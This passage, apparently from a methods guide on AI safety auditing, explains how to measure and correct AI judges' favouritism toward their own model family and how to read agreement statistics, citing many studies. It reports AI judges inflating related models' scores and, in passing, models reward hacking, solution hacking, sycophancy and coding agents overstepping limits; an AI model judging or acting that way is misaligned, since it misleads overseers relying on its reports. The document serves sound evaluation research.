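Most auditing panels give each passage its own mark, so an auditor can be generous to everyone and the judge effect no longer disappears. Comparing auditors on the same passages then mixes favour with leniency, while comparing passages for one auditor still mixes favour with quality. The solution is to do both:

own-family effect = (auditor's mark for its family − auditor's mark for other families) − (other auditors' mark for that family − other auditors' mark for other families)

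This is K-Bench's formula for self-preference, applied to a whole family. As there, the first bracket removes leniency and the second removes quality.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) shows the difference in a small set of results. Models wrote descriptions of how parts of a neural network work, and two judges scored the descriptions from 0 to 1.

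| Judge | GPT's descriptions | Claude's descriptions | Gemini's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The GPT and Gemini judges show almost no own-family bias after accounting for the Gemini judge's general leniency. The Gemini judge scored GPT's descriptions 0.10 higher than the GPT judge did, and Gemini's 0.07 higher. Alone, these gaps would suggest that GPT scores its own descriptions too low and Gemini scores its own too high, but the Gemini judge also scored Claude's descriptions 0.09 higher. With Claude's descriptions as the point of comparison, GPT's own-family effect is (0.48 − 0.59) − (0.58 − 0.68) = −0.01, and Gemini's is (0.67 − 0.68) − (0.60 − 0.59) = −0.02.

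Claude's descriptions are a good comparison here because Claude is related to neither judge. If Gemini's descriptions had been the comparison for GPT's, any favour the Gemini judge showed Gemini would have counted as the GPT judge favouring GPT. Researchers should therefore leave out scores that comparison judges give to models from their own family.

The double difference also assumes that a lenient judge raises every mark by the same amount. Both judges gave a fourth model, Qwen, almost the same low mark (0.28 and 0.27), so Gemini's extra leniency didn't extend to poor descriptions. With Qwen as the comparison, GPT's effect would have been −0.11 and Gemini's +0.08. The comparison passages should therefore be close in quality to the family's own.

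DeShong and colleagues applied a double difference to their two coaches, with Gemma as the neutral judge. On correctness, the Qwen judge scored the Qwen coach 0.036 below the Granite coach, while Gemma scored it 0.015 above. The effect is about −0.05, with an interval from −0.085 to −0.016, which is the opposite of family preference. Of 14 such comparisons, five pointed towards family preference, none of them clearly. However, Gemma and the Granite judge gave full marks for correctness and completeness more than 80% of the time, which left little room for a preference to appear in the scores.

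Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, used a related method on image captions. Twelve models captioned 4,500 pictures and then scored all the captions, giving about 1.3 million scores. The team rescaled each judge's average scores to the same mean and spread to remove differences in leniency. They then did the same across judges for each caption writer to remove differences in quality. All 12 models favoured their own captions, and models in some families also favoured captions by related models. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, favoured captions by other LLaVA models.

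Koyama and colleagues suggest that these relatives share training data and the component that links image processing to the language model. The researchers measure self-preference in standard deviations, which shows which judge stands out but not by how many marks. InternVL2.5-8B scored 3.02, and the maximum possible with 12 judges is about 3.3. Even a small difference in marks can produce a score that high if the other 11 judges nearly agree.

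### Human scores as the measure of quality

A double difference takes the other judges' view of quality as its standard. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people instead. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, giving 5,364 answers. Three trained raters scored each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the nine models scored the same answers with the same rubric. The team then fitted a regression, a formula whose weights a computer chooses to match the data as closely as possible:

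judge's mark = constant + judge's leniency + sensitivity × human mark + self-preference + family preference + effect of the quality scored + noise

Family preference is the extra score a judge gives an answer from a related model over one from an unrelated model when humans scored the two answers equally. It excludes the judge's own answers, which are all that self-preference covers. Sensitivity is how much the judge's score rises when the human score rises by one point.

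The GPT and Claude judges gave related models higher marks than the human scores warranted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, inflated the marks of both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The Llama and Mistral judges did not show this bias. The biases were small, but so were the gaps between models, because judges' average marks mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were about 0.02 apart, roughly the size of the measured self-preference.

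The regression controls for the candidate's quality only through the human marks, which were noisy. All three raters gave the same mark 81% of the time, but mostly because high marks were so common, and agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Noisy marks correct for quality only in part, and the remaining differences in quality can end up in the family term. Strong families would then seem to favour themselves, which is the same problem as in Awuni and colleagues' row comparison. Llama and Mistral each included one of the two weakest models, so this could help explain why only GPT and Claude seemed biased.

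Two of the team's checks make this less likely to be the whole explanation. The GPT and Claude effects remained when the researchers removed the two weakest models' answers, and when they replaced the human marks with the average marks of judges from a family left out of the analysis. Controlling for answer length also made almost no difference. But the regression can't distinguish favouritism from a taste that judges in a family share and people don't.

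### Family preference when scoring against a checklist

Pombal and colleagues also calculated their checklist ratio for families, using the failures of related models in place of the judge's own. A ratio of 1 again means no favouritism. The study covered 12 models from five families, on checkable instructions, code and medical conversations.

| Judges | Instructions | Code | Medical conversations |
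|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.50 | 8.95 | 1.10 |
| Claude 4.5 (two models) | 1.07–1.10 | 1.62–1.70 | 0.89–0.91 |
| Qwen 3 (three models) | 1.04–1.18 | 1.15–1.41 | 1.00–1.06 |
| Gemma 3 (three models) | 1.03–1.04 | 0.94–1.27 | 1.02–1.22 |
| Llama 4 (two models) | 1.06–1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72–0.78 |

On code, 11 of the 12 judges clearly favoured related models. GPT-OSS-120B had a higher ratio for GPT-5's failures (8.95) than for its own (5.97). On the checkable instructions, only three of the family ratios were clearly above 1. On the medical conversations, the Llama and Claude judges wrongly passed a smaller share of failures from related models than from unrelated ones. The Claude result is the opposite of the one in *Play Favorites*, but the models and tasks were different, so neither result can be generalised to all Claude judges.

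The large ratios for the OpenAI models need caution because the study included only two OpenAI models, so each ratio depends on the failures of a single relative. Each ratio also compares how one judge scores different models' failures, so it has the same weakness as a row comparison. If the faults in GPT-OSS-120B's programs are unusually hard for any judge to spot, GPT-5 will pass more of those programs even if it doesn't favour them.

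Pombal and colleagues' figures for the medical conversations allow a fairer comparison. They show how far each judge scored each model above or below the reference score, on a scale of 0 to 100, after removing the judge's average error. GPT-OSS-120B underrated GPT-5 by 2.0 points, but the ten judges from other families underrated it by an average of 4.8 points, so GPT-OSS-120B was 2.8 points more lenient than they were. In the other direction, GPT-5 was only 0.5 points more lenient towards GPT-OSS-120B.

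These figures depend on which judges are used for comparison. Measured against only the largest judge from each of the other four families, the two effects shrink to about 0.4 and 0.1 points. This comparison may understate the effect, because the reference score was a majority vote that included those four judges and GPT-OSS-120B, so their scores were bound to be close to it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.37 counts only the failures that it wrongly passed, whereas the scores include its mistakes in both directions.

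## Whether auditors from the victim's family should be excluded

The company in the invented audit kept family A off its panel before it had any evidence that family A's model would score unfairly. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. An auditor may score its own family's passages differently from equally good passages by other models.
2. The error leans one way, so scoring more passages does not average it out.
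3. Hiding the author's name does not fully remove the error.
4. Leaving the related auditor out does less harm than the error would.

The argument depends most on the claim about harm, which also has the least evidence. That claim matters most because a biased auditor can be worth keeping if removing it would make the panel worse.

### What one related auditor does to the result

Suppose the company had put family A's model on the panel in place of family B's. The new auditor misses 30% of its own family's harmful passages and makes no other mistakes, so it flags 28 of the 40 harmful passages under attack and 7 of the 10 without it. The auditors from C and D are always right. If the company averages the three auditors' rates, it gets

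attacked: (28 + 40 + 40) / 3 = 36%

unattacked: (7 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 9%

The attack now seems to add 27 points of harm instead of 30. The same panel would give an equally harmful victim from an unrelated family the correct score of 40%, so family A's model looks 4 points safer by comparison.

A bigger audit would not reduce this error. With 100 attacked passages, a rate of 40% has a sampling margin of about ±10 points, which is too wide to reveal a 4-point error. With 10,000 passages, the margin shrinks to ±1 point but the error stays at 4, so the false difference would look more certain.

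The attack's measured effect shrinks here because the auditor misses a fixed share of the harm, and there is more harm to miss under attack. A constant error would cancel out, as it does with marks out of ten. If the auditor lowered both rates by 6 points, the panel would average 38% and 8%, which still gives the true difference of 30 points. The comparison with the unrelated rival would still be wrong by 2 points.

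The rule for combining scores matters too. Under a majority vote, C and D would outvote A on every passage and the panel would report the correct 40% and 10%. Real auditors sometimes disagree, though, and A's vote decides the result whenever C and D split. If the auditors' mistakes are independent,

loss in panel's detection rate = share of harmful passages on which the other two split × extra share that the related auditor misses

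If C and D each miss 10% of harmful passages, they split on 18% of them (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Replacing an unrelated auditor that misses 10% with a related one that misses 30% then lowers the panel's detection rate by 3.6 points, and so lowers the attacked harm rate by 1.4 points. Averaging would lower the harm rate by 2.7 points. Majority voting protects better than averaging as long as the other two auditors split on fewer than a third of the harmful passages.

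### How related auditors behave on real panels

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models negotiate with one another over a job, a price and a licence. Eight judges from six developers then counted each negotiator's lies and rated its reputation. The judges saw roles such as "recruiter" instead of model names. The study estimated own-family effects with a regression version of the double difference, comparing different judges' scores for the same negotiator in the same conversation.

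| Judges | Own-family effect on lies per message | Own-family effect on reputation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +0.063 | +0.013 |
| Grok | −0.078 | +0.002 |
| Gemini | +0.005 | +0.010 |
| Claude | −0.034 | −0.013 |

Every effect except Gemini's on lies is statistically significant. The GPT judges found more lies in GPT models' messages than the other judges did, yet rated those models' reputations higher. The Claude judge did the reverse. The direction of the error therefore depends on both the question and the family, so researchers cannot safely guess it in advance. Because the team removed the models' names, the results also support the view that blinding does not remove all of the error. The judges did not score an unredacted version, so the size of any benefit from blinding is unknown.

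Some of these effects may come from poor judging rather than favouritism. The Claude judge's lie counts correlated only weakly with those of human annotators (0.247). A judge that barely distinguishes honest negotiators from dishonest ones will count too few lies for any model that lies often, including models from its own family.

Zhu and colleagues describe the effects as small, but some gaps between models are smaller. Without extra planning tools, GPT-5 scored 0.641 for reputation and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.632. On lies, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about two points apart, at 33.9% and 31.7%, while the GPT judges' own-family effect was about six lies per hundred messages. Correcting for that effect could reverse the order of those two models.

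When the team left out all same-family scores, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.96 for reputation and 0.95 for lies, and no model moved more than two places. That check averaged scores across the whole panel, where no family had more than two of the eight judges. The published scores come from GPT-5 alone for lies and GPT-5.2 alone for reputation, so no other judges reduce the effect of any family bias. The stable rankings are therefore weaker evidence against family bias in the published scores than they seem.

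Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, found no favouritism in a task that leaves less room for it. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and had 12 automated reviewers look for them. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided whether each review had found each error. For the eight reviewers that ran on a single family's model, the same-family judge credited 1.4 percentage points fewer detections than the other two judges on the astrophysics papers, and 0.2 points fewer on the machine-learning papers.

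The judges' disagreements also give no sign that judges favoured reviewers from their own family. When the panel split two to one, the same-family judge was the lone dissenter in 25.2% of the astrophysics cases and 23.2% of the machine-learning cases, compared with the one third expected if all three judges dissented equally often. A judge biased towards its own family would often be the only one to credit the reviewer with a detection but seldom the only one to deny it, so the overall share is hard to interpret. Cases where only one judge credited the reviewer are a better test. The same-family judge cast that vote in 16.9% of these cases for astrophysics and 24.3% for machine learning, again below a third.

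These judges had a list of the planted errors to check each review against, and they were unanimous in 93.5% of cases, so a single vote could have decided at most 6.5% of the panel's initial verdicts. Zubeldia and colleagues used another panel, without a list, to decide whether complaints about the unaltered papers were justified. Correlations between pairs of its judges ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 on the first panel. The family test covered only the panel with the list, so it is weak evidence about auditors that have to decide for themselves whether something is harmful.

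*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* tested whether auditors read their own model's writing more accurately. Four models each played seven people whose relative had just been diagnosed with dementia, and every character had a specified psychological profile. The same models then tried, as auditors, to recover the profiles from the conversations. Their scores correlated with the true profiles at 0.694 on average for conversations by their own model and 0.652 for the others. The gap could easily be chance (p = 0.50), and the paper treats it as an absence of evidence for a family effect rather than evidence against one.

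The effect also varies between auditors. The paper reports that GPT-4.1 and Mistral-Medium did slightly better on their own conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about the same, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse. But some models' conversations were easier for every auditor to read. Correcting for this by applying the double difference to the published correlations gives own-model effects of +0.22 for Mistral, +0.05 for DeepSeek, −0.02 for Claude and −0.08 for GPT-4.1, so the signs for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 reverse. Mistral's large effect is due in large part to its low correlation on DeepSeek's conversations (0.349). If an auditor does read its own family's conversations more accurately, that is a reason to keep it on the panel when accuracy matters more than equal treatment.

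*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models on their replies to simulated users at risk of suicide or self-harm. The three judges were Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the 25 included models related to each of them. Llama 4 Maverick was also scored and came last, which is poor evidence of self-preference. But the three highest-scoring models were all Muse models from Meta, which also develops Llama.

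The team tested whether the results depended on the panel by having three different judges, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, score one set of replies from all 25 models. The new panel's scores were 0.045 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its ranking correlated with the original at 0.996, and the top five models kept their order. Meta's lead therefore did not depend on having a Meta judge. Both panels included a Google judge, though not the same one, so the comparison is less informative about favouritism towards Google's models.

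Rein and colleagues found the opposite of family preference in a further experiment. They showed each model one of its own replies that had failed a criterion, beside another model's reply that had met it, and asked which was better to send. The models chose the other model's reply 27.7% of the time when that model was from their own family and 33.9% when it was from a different family.

### The risk of shared blind spots

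A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one, and related models may share such mistakes. If every model in family A wrongly learned that two medicines are safe to take together, family A's auditor will mark that advice as harmless whichever model wrote it, so hiding names and disguising style won't prevent this error.

This is a separate reason for using another family, and it applies even when tests find no favouritism. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had a model play a text adventure and eventually declare whether its quest was complete. The game software provided the correct answer, so no judge had to decide whether the player was right. Language models did part of the later analysis, which Bronder checked using both related and unrelated models.

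Bronder had fresh sessions of a model from the lead analyst's own family review the analyst's work. One session overturned a central claim, that a control run was free of a certain distortion, by scanning every turn when the analyst had read only some. Related auditors can therefore catch mistakes caused by careless reading, but a misunderstanding shared by the whole family is harder for them to find. Bronder also had the headline counts extracted and coded again across model families.

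Using another family helps only if it has different blind spots. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, one of the researchers checked 132 of the panel's decisions without seeing the verdicts and agreed with 127. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a reviewer with finding an error and the human had not. Five cases from one paper are weak evidence, but the panel was more lenient than the human in all of them, even though its judges came from three developers. The family test could not have detected a leniency shared by all three, because it compares the judges with one another.

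### What exclusion costs

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) compared a panel with and without self-judging on detecting "solution hacking", in which a model gets the right answer to a science problem by guessing or searching instead of deriving it. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which model had written them. The panel agreed with the experts 77.7% of the time when its members could judge their own solutions and 75.4% when they could not.

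The drop is about seven solutions, and without a margin of error it could be chance. Agreement fell most in chemistry, from 68.7% to 64.9%, and barely fell in physics, from 82.0% to 81.6%. Ren and colleagues kept the rule despite the lower agreement.

An auditor can agree with experts more often than another auditor and still be less fair. The family-A auditor in the worked example misses 15 of the 50 harmful passages and makes no other mistakes, so it judges 92.5% of the 200 passages correctly. An unrelated auditor that misses 5% of harmful passages and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, regardless of their source, makes 17.5 mistakes on average and is right 91.3% of the time. The family-A auditor is slightly more accurate, but used alone, it makes family A's model look 12 points safer under attack than an equally harmful rival, while the unrelated auditor treats the two models alike.

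Excluding related auditors weakens a panel much more when few capable auditors are available. The 13 negotiators in Zhu and colleagues' study included GPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude models, so only two of the eight judges, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, came from a different family than every negotiator. They were also the two worst judges of lying. Their counts correlated with the human annotators' at 0.214 and 0.213, compared with 0.755 for GPT-5. The loss would have been smaller for reputation, at about 0.61 compared with 0.726 for GPT-5.2. Zhu and colleagues chose the judges that best matched the annotators and accepted that they shared families with some of the negotiators.

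Where many auditors are about equally good, excluding the victim's family can have almost no effect on the quality of the panel. Rein and colleagues ranked all 455 possible three-judge panels from a pool of 15 candidates by their agreement with clinicians on 75 conversations. The replacement panel came 308th, but its kappa was 0.718, only 0.014 below the top panel's. A company with a similar pool could reject many panels for including models from the victim's family and still find a good one.

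A smaller panel also gives noisier averages, but that cost shrinks as the number of passages grows. Suppose three otherwise unbiased auditors mark N passages out of ten, and one of them favours the victim by b marks. Each mark also has a random error with standard deviation σ, independent of the others. Keeping the related auditor puts an error of b/3 into the average, or b²/9 when squared. Dropping it raises the variance of the average from σ²/3N to σ²/2N. Exclusion therefore gives the smaller expected squared error when

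b > σ × √(1.5 / N)

With σ = 2, the threshold is about 0.77 marks for 10 passages and 0.24 for 100. GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference in K-Bench was 0.83. However, the formula leaves out the auditors' skill. If the related auditor is the only one that can recognise a certain kind of harm, more passages will not make up for excluding that auditor.

### How exclusion can create a new bias

Removing one of three auditors leaves two, which can tie. Zubeldia and colleagues recalculated their results with each auditor removed in turn. With all three auditors, Skepthical, a reviewer the team built, found 70.6% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers. Without the Google auditor, and with ties counted as misses, its rate fell to 63.3%, and its lead over a reviewer based on GPT-5.5 fell from 9.3 points to 2.6. When ties counted as detections, Skepthical's rate stayed within 1.7 points of the three-auditor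 figure whichever auditor was removed.

The same thing can happen in the hypothetical audit. Suppose each auditor misses 10% of harmful passages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows the harm rate the panel would report under attack when the true rate is 40%.

| Panel and rule | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|
| Three auditors, majority vote | 39.3% |
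| Two auditors, ties count as harmless | 32.6% |
| Two auditors, ties count as harmful | 45.5% |

If excluding the related auditor leaves two auditors for family A's model and three for an equally harmful rival, and ties count as harmless, family A's model looks almost 7 points safer. The related auditor in the first example caused an error of only 4 points, so researchers should replace an excluded auditor rather than use a smaller panel.

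Even with marks out of ten, where ties do not matter, victims that face different auditors are hard to compare. K-Bench shows how badly the obvious remedy can misfire. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 and Claude Opus 5 6.40. The other two judges averaged 8.10 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.22 for Claude. These figures give three possible results:

| Rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges mark both models | 8.03 | 7.61 |
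| GPT-5.6 Sol does not mark itself | 8.10 | 7.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol marks neither model | 8.10 | 8.22 |

Stopping GPT-5.6 Sol from marking itself increases its lead over Claude. It was the strictest judge, so its mark for itself, though generous by its own standards, was low by the other judges' standards. Without that mark, its strictness lowers only Claude's score. Removing GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge of both models puts Claude first. The marks can't show which order is right, but they do show that banning self-judging is no substitute for giving every victim the same panel.

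### Four ways to handle related auditors

Researchers can use a fixed outside panel, in which the same unrelated auditors score every victim, or a balanced panel, in which every family is represented and every auditor scores everything. They can also rotate auditors from a larger pool so that none scores a model from its own family, or allow same-family scoring and correct the results afterwards.

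| Remedy | Relatives score the victim | Every victim has the same auditors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outside panel | No | Yes | Needs good auditors that are unrelated to every victim |
| Balanced panel | Yes | Yes | Family effects cancel only if they are equal |
| Rotation | No | No | Some victims get stricter auditors than others |
| Statistical correction | Yes | Yes | Needs a precise estimate of the family effect |

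A fixed outside panel suits the company in the invented audit because there is only one victim, and families B, C and D can supply the three auditors if their models are competent. The same auditors score the attacked and unattacked passages, so neither favouritism towards family A nor a change of panel can distort the comparison. Such a panel is harder to assemble when a study adds victims from other families, because each new family rules out more auditors.

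Some victims may have no unrelated auditor available. Skepthical combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the same three developers that supplied its judges. Zubeldia and colleagues addressed this concern indirectly. Their judges had not favoured reviewers built on a model from the judge's own family, so there was no sign of a bias that might have helped Skepthical. This is reasonable evidence if a judge treats a mixed system the same way as one built only on models from its own family.

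A balanced panel is meant to spread same-family bias evenly across victims, not remove it. Suppose families A, B, C and D each supply one auditor and one victim, and 40% of each victim's passages are harmful. Each auditor misses 30% of the harmful passages from its own family but scores the other families correctly. Each victim then gets one rate of 28% and three of 40%, for an average of 37%. The victims correctly tie in the ranking, but every average is 3 points too low. A balanced panel is therefore better for ranking victims than for estimating their rates.

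The family effects in the negotiation study differed widely. On lies, the GPT judges' effect was +0.063 per message and the Grok judge's was −0.078, a difference of 0.141. A quarter of that difference would remain on a panel with one judge from each of four families, so a GPT model would appear to tell about 3.5 more lies per hundred messages than an equally honest Grok model.

Rotation spreads the work over more auditors, so that no single auditor's habits dominate. A study with six families could send each passage to three auditors chosen at random from the five unrelated ones. The attacked and unattacked replies to the same request should go to the same three, for the same reason as with rotating roles. Comparisons between victims need more care, because the strictest auditor never scores the victim from its own family. Researchers can estimate each auditor's strictness from passages that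 several auditors have scored, then adjust that auditor's scores to remove it. This works only if enough passages are scored by more than one auditor and a strict auditor is about equally strict with good and bad passages.

Correcting a related auditor's scores requires a good estimate of how many harmful passages it misses. If family A's auditor misses 30% of the harmful passages written by family-A models and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 28% becomes 28 / 0.7 = 40%. If the company estimates the 30% from 50 family-A passages that people have labelled as harmful, the margin of error is about ±13 points, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 34% to 49%. With 500 such passages the range narrows to between 38% and 42%, but a company that can pay for that much human labelling has less need of the related auditor.

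A related auditor can still be useful outside the main result. The company could have family A's model score all 200 passages, keep those scores out of the panel's verdicts, and publish the harm rates with and without them. This would add the cost of a fourth auditor but leave the panel's composition and voting rule unchanged. To test whether family A's model is lenient only towards its own family, the company would also need all the auditors to score some passages by unrelated models. If the two sets of harm rates differ, people can label the passages on which family A's auditor and the panel disagreed, to see whether that auditor was too lenient towards its family or the panel had missed something.

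## What agreement between auditors shows and does not show

High agreement between auditors is good evidence that they can apply the rubric consistently, but weaker evidence that their verdicts are correct, because auditors who agree may have made the same mistake. The strength of the evidence for correctness depends on how often they would have agreed by chance and how often they err together. If two auditors disagree about whether a passage is harmful, at least one of them is wrong.

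### Raw agreement and agreement by chance

Raw agreement is the share of passages that two auditors label in the same way. It can be high for auditors that have little in common, because any two auditors that call nearly everything coherent will usually match. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

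Chance agreement, as *AdversaBench* (2026) explains, is what two judges would reach if they voted independently, each at its own usual rate.

Suppose two auditors check the same 100 passages for coherence. Both call 88 of them coherent and 2 incoherent. They split on the other 10, and each auditor calls 5 of those incoherent. Raw agreement is 90%. Each auditor has called 93 passages coherent and 7 incoherent, so

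chance agreement = 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87

kappa = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23

If they instead agree on 45 coherent and 45 incoherent passages and again split evenly on the other 10, raw agreement is still 90%. But each auditor has used each label 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80.

The kappa of 0.23 reflects a real weakness, since the auditors agreed on only 2 of the 12 passages that either of them called incoherent. Incoherent passages were so few that a program that called every passage coherent would match each auditor on 93 passages, which is more than the auditors match each other.

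Real audits of refusals also show that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), an LLM judge and a human annotator agreed 96% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal, but kappa was only 0.48. On whether replies contained external references, they agreed less often, 94% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.82. If the judge used each label as often as the human did, the rarer label applied to about 4% of replies for refusal and 21% for external references. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports 94.8% agreement between human raters and an automated judge of attacks, with a kappa of 0.90. Kappa can be that high at 94.8% agreement only if the two labels were about equally common.

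Kappa can fall below 0 even when raw agreement is high. If the two invented auditors agreed on 90 coherent passages and no incoherent ones, kappa would be −0.05. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning, ratings of the form of summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. Nearly all the ratings fell in one category. For counts in the same paper that were well spread out, kappa was 0.85 or higher.

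Rare labels don't always fully explain a low kappa. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared LLM judges with people on whether coding agents had overstepped their limits. One judge's kappa was 0.85 for violations involving file reading and slightly below 0 for two other kinds. Some kinds of violation were very rare, which lowers kappa, but the disagreements also clustered in runs with exceptionally long logs. The judges may have failed to track what the agent had done, which would be a real failure of judgement.

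Some researchers leave kappa out when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For yes-or-no labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it is 0.80 in both invented cases and gives no information beyond the 90% raw agreement. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.89 for the lopsided labels and 0.80 for the balanced ones. In the lopsided case, the auditors rarely agreed about which passages were incoherent, and neither PABAK nor AC1 shows this.

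However, a few judgments can change kappa sharply when a label is rare. If the invented auditors had agreed on 4 incoherent passages instead of 2, and split on 8 instead of 10, kappa would have doubled from 0.23 to 0.46. It is safest to publish the counts behind the statistic (88, 2, 5 and 5 here), because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

Researchers also need to calculate raw agreement and kappa on the same items. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairwise comparisons, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 84.9% and kappa was 0.511. Correcting for chance explains only part of that gap. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called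 a tie, which probably accounts for much of the rest.

### Choosing a statistic

Cohen's kappa works for two auditors. With more than two, even raw agreement needs a definition. Bosco and Srinivasan report 72.8% agreement among four automated judges. If this is the share of items on which all four agreed, then pairs of judges agreed on 82% to 86% of items on average, depending on whether the remaining items split two to two or three to one.

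Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more auditors. Researchers find the share of auditor pairs that agree on each passage, average it across passages, and correct for chance using the overall proportion of each label. Every passage needs the same number of scores. The order of the labels makes no difference, so a disagreement between "harmless" and "slightly harmful" counts as much as one between "harmless" and "extremely harmful".

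Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Researchers estimate the expected disagreement by pairing scores at random across all passages. They also choose how much each kind of disagreement counts, so on an ordered scale, scores of 7 and 8 can count as a smaller disagreement than scores of 2 and 8. If a passage is missing a score, the scores from the other auditors still count. Slater and colleagues needed this because two of their transcripts were too long for one of their three judges to read.

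For numerical marks, the intraclass correlation shows how much of the variation comes from the passages. Let P be the variance between passages, A the variance caused by some auditors being stricter than others, and E the remaining variance. Then

reliability of one auditor = P / (P + A + E)

reliability of the average of k auditors = P / (P + (A + E) / k)

If P is 4, A is 1 and E is 3, reliability is 0.50 for one auditor and 0.75 for the average of three. When the same auditors score everything and only the ranking matters, it is reasonable to leave A out, which raises the figure for one auditor to 0.57. A paper that reports an intraclass correlation therefore has to name the version. *From Judgments to Issues* names the single-rater version that includes differences in strictness.

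| Statistic | Suitable for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | A first look at any set of labels | High whenever one label dominates |
| Cohen's kappa | Two auditors; a weighted version suits ordered scales | Unstable when a label is rare |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more auditors with unordered labels | Needs equally many scores per passage |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of auditors, missing scores, ordered scales | Low when nearly all scores are alike |
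| Intraclass correlation | Numerical marks and panel averages | Has several versions with different values |

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, but they use different words for similar values. *AdversaBench* describes a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 as moderate, while Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, call almost the same range substantial.

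A shared mistake counts as agreement in all of these statistics. If every auditor gives a harmless passage a 9 for harm because it contains the word "bomb", the passage stands out from the others, which adds to P and raises the intraclass correlation.

### How agreement varies with the question

The same auditors can agree well on one question and poorly on another. Slater and colleagues' three outside judges scored coding transcripts for three kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives the ordinal alpha for all three judges and the rank correlation for each pair.

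| Behaviour | Alpha | GLM and Kimi | GLM and MiniMax | Kimi and MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Reward hacking | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Sycophancy here meant endorsing a bad code change under pressure from the user, and harmful compliance meant following harmful instructions mixed in with ordinary ones. GLM and Kimi ranked the harmful compliance transcripts almost identically, so most of the disagreement about them involved MiniMax. The alphas alone therefore don't show that harmful compliance is the hardest to define. MiniMax may be a weaker judge, or it may have detected something the other two missed. Slater and colleagues collected no human scores, so the results can't show which.

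The judges also rated how realistic each scenario was, but alpha was 0.15 or lower for all three behaviours. Slater and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the scores, since most group averages were between 7.4 and 8.7 out of 10. When scenarios barely differ, a one-point disagreement between judges is as large as the differences they are trying to detect. The narrow range may not fully explain the low alpha, though. GLM's and Kimi's realism scores correlated at 0.68 in the reward-hacking audits, which suggests that those scenarios did differ somewhat in realism, although MiniMax's scores correlated with theirs at about 0.3.

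Differences in strictness can also limit agreement. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decided whether statements in privacy policies contradicted each other. On one collection, the Anthropic judge found contradictions in 13.0% of cases and the Google judge in 6.5%. Even if the Anthropic judge had confirmed every contradiction the Google judge found, the two would have disagreed on 6.5% of cases, and their kappa could not have exceeded 0.64. It was 0.40. The Anthropic and OpenAI judges, whose rates were closer, had a kappa of 0.59. A low kappa can therefore mean that auditors set different thresholds. Researchers can fix this with a clearer rubric more easily than they can fix confusion about what a contradiction is.

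Agreement also depends on the kind of question. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) had 18 defects in a system's written instructions classified twice. Kappa was 0.80 for the type of defect but 0.46 for its severity. A panel that agrees on whether a passage is harmful may disagree on how harmful it is, so researchers should report agreement for each question separately.

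### Auditors that agree on the wrong answer

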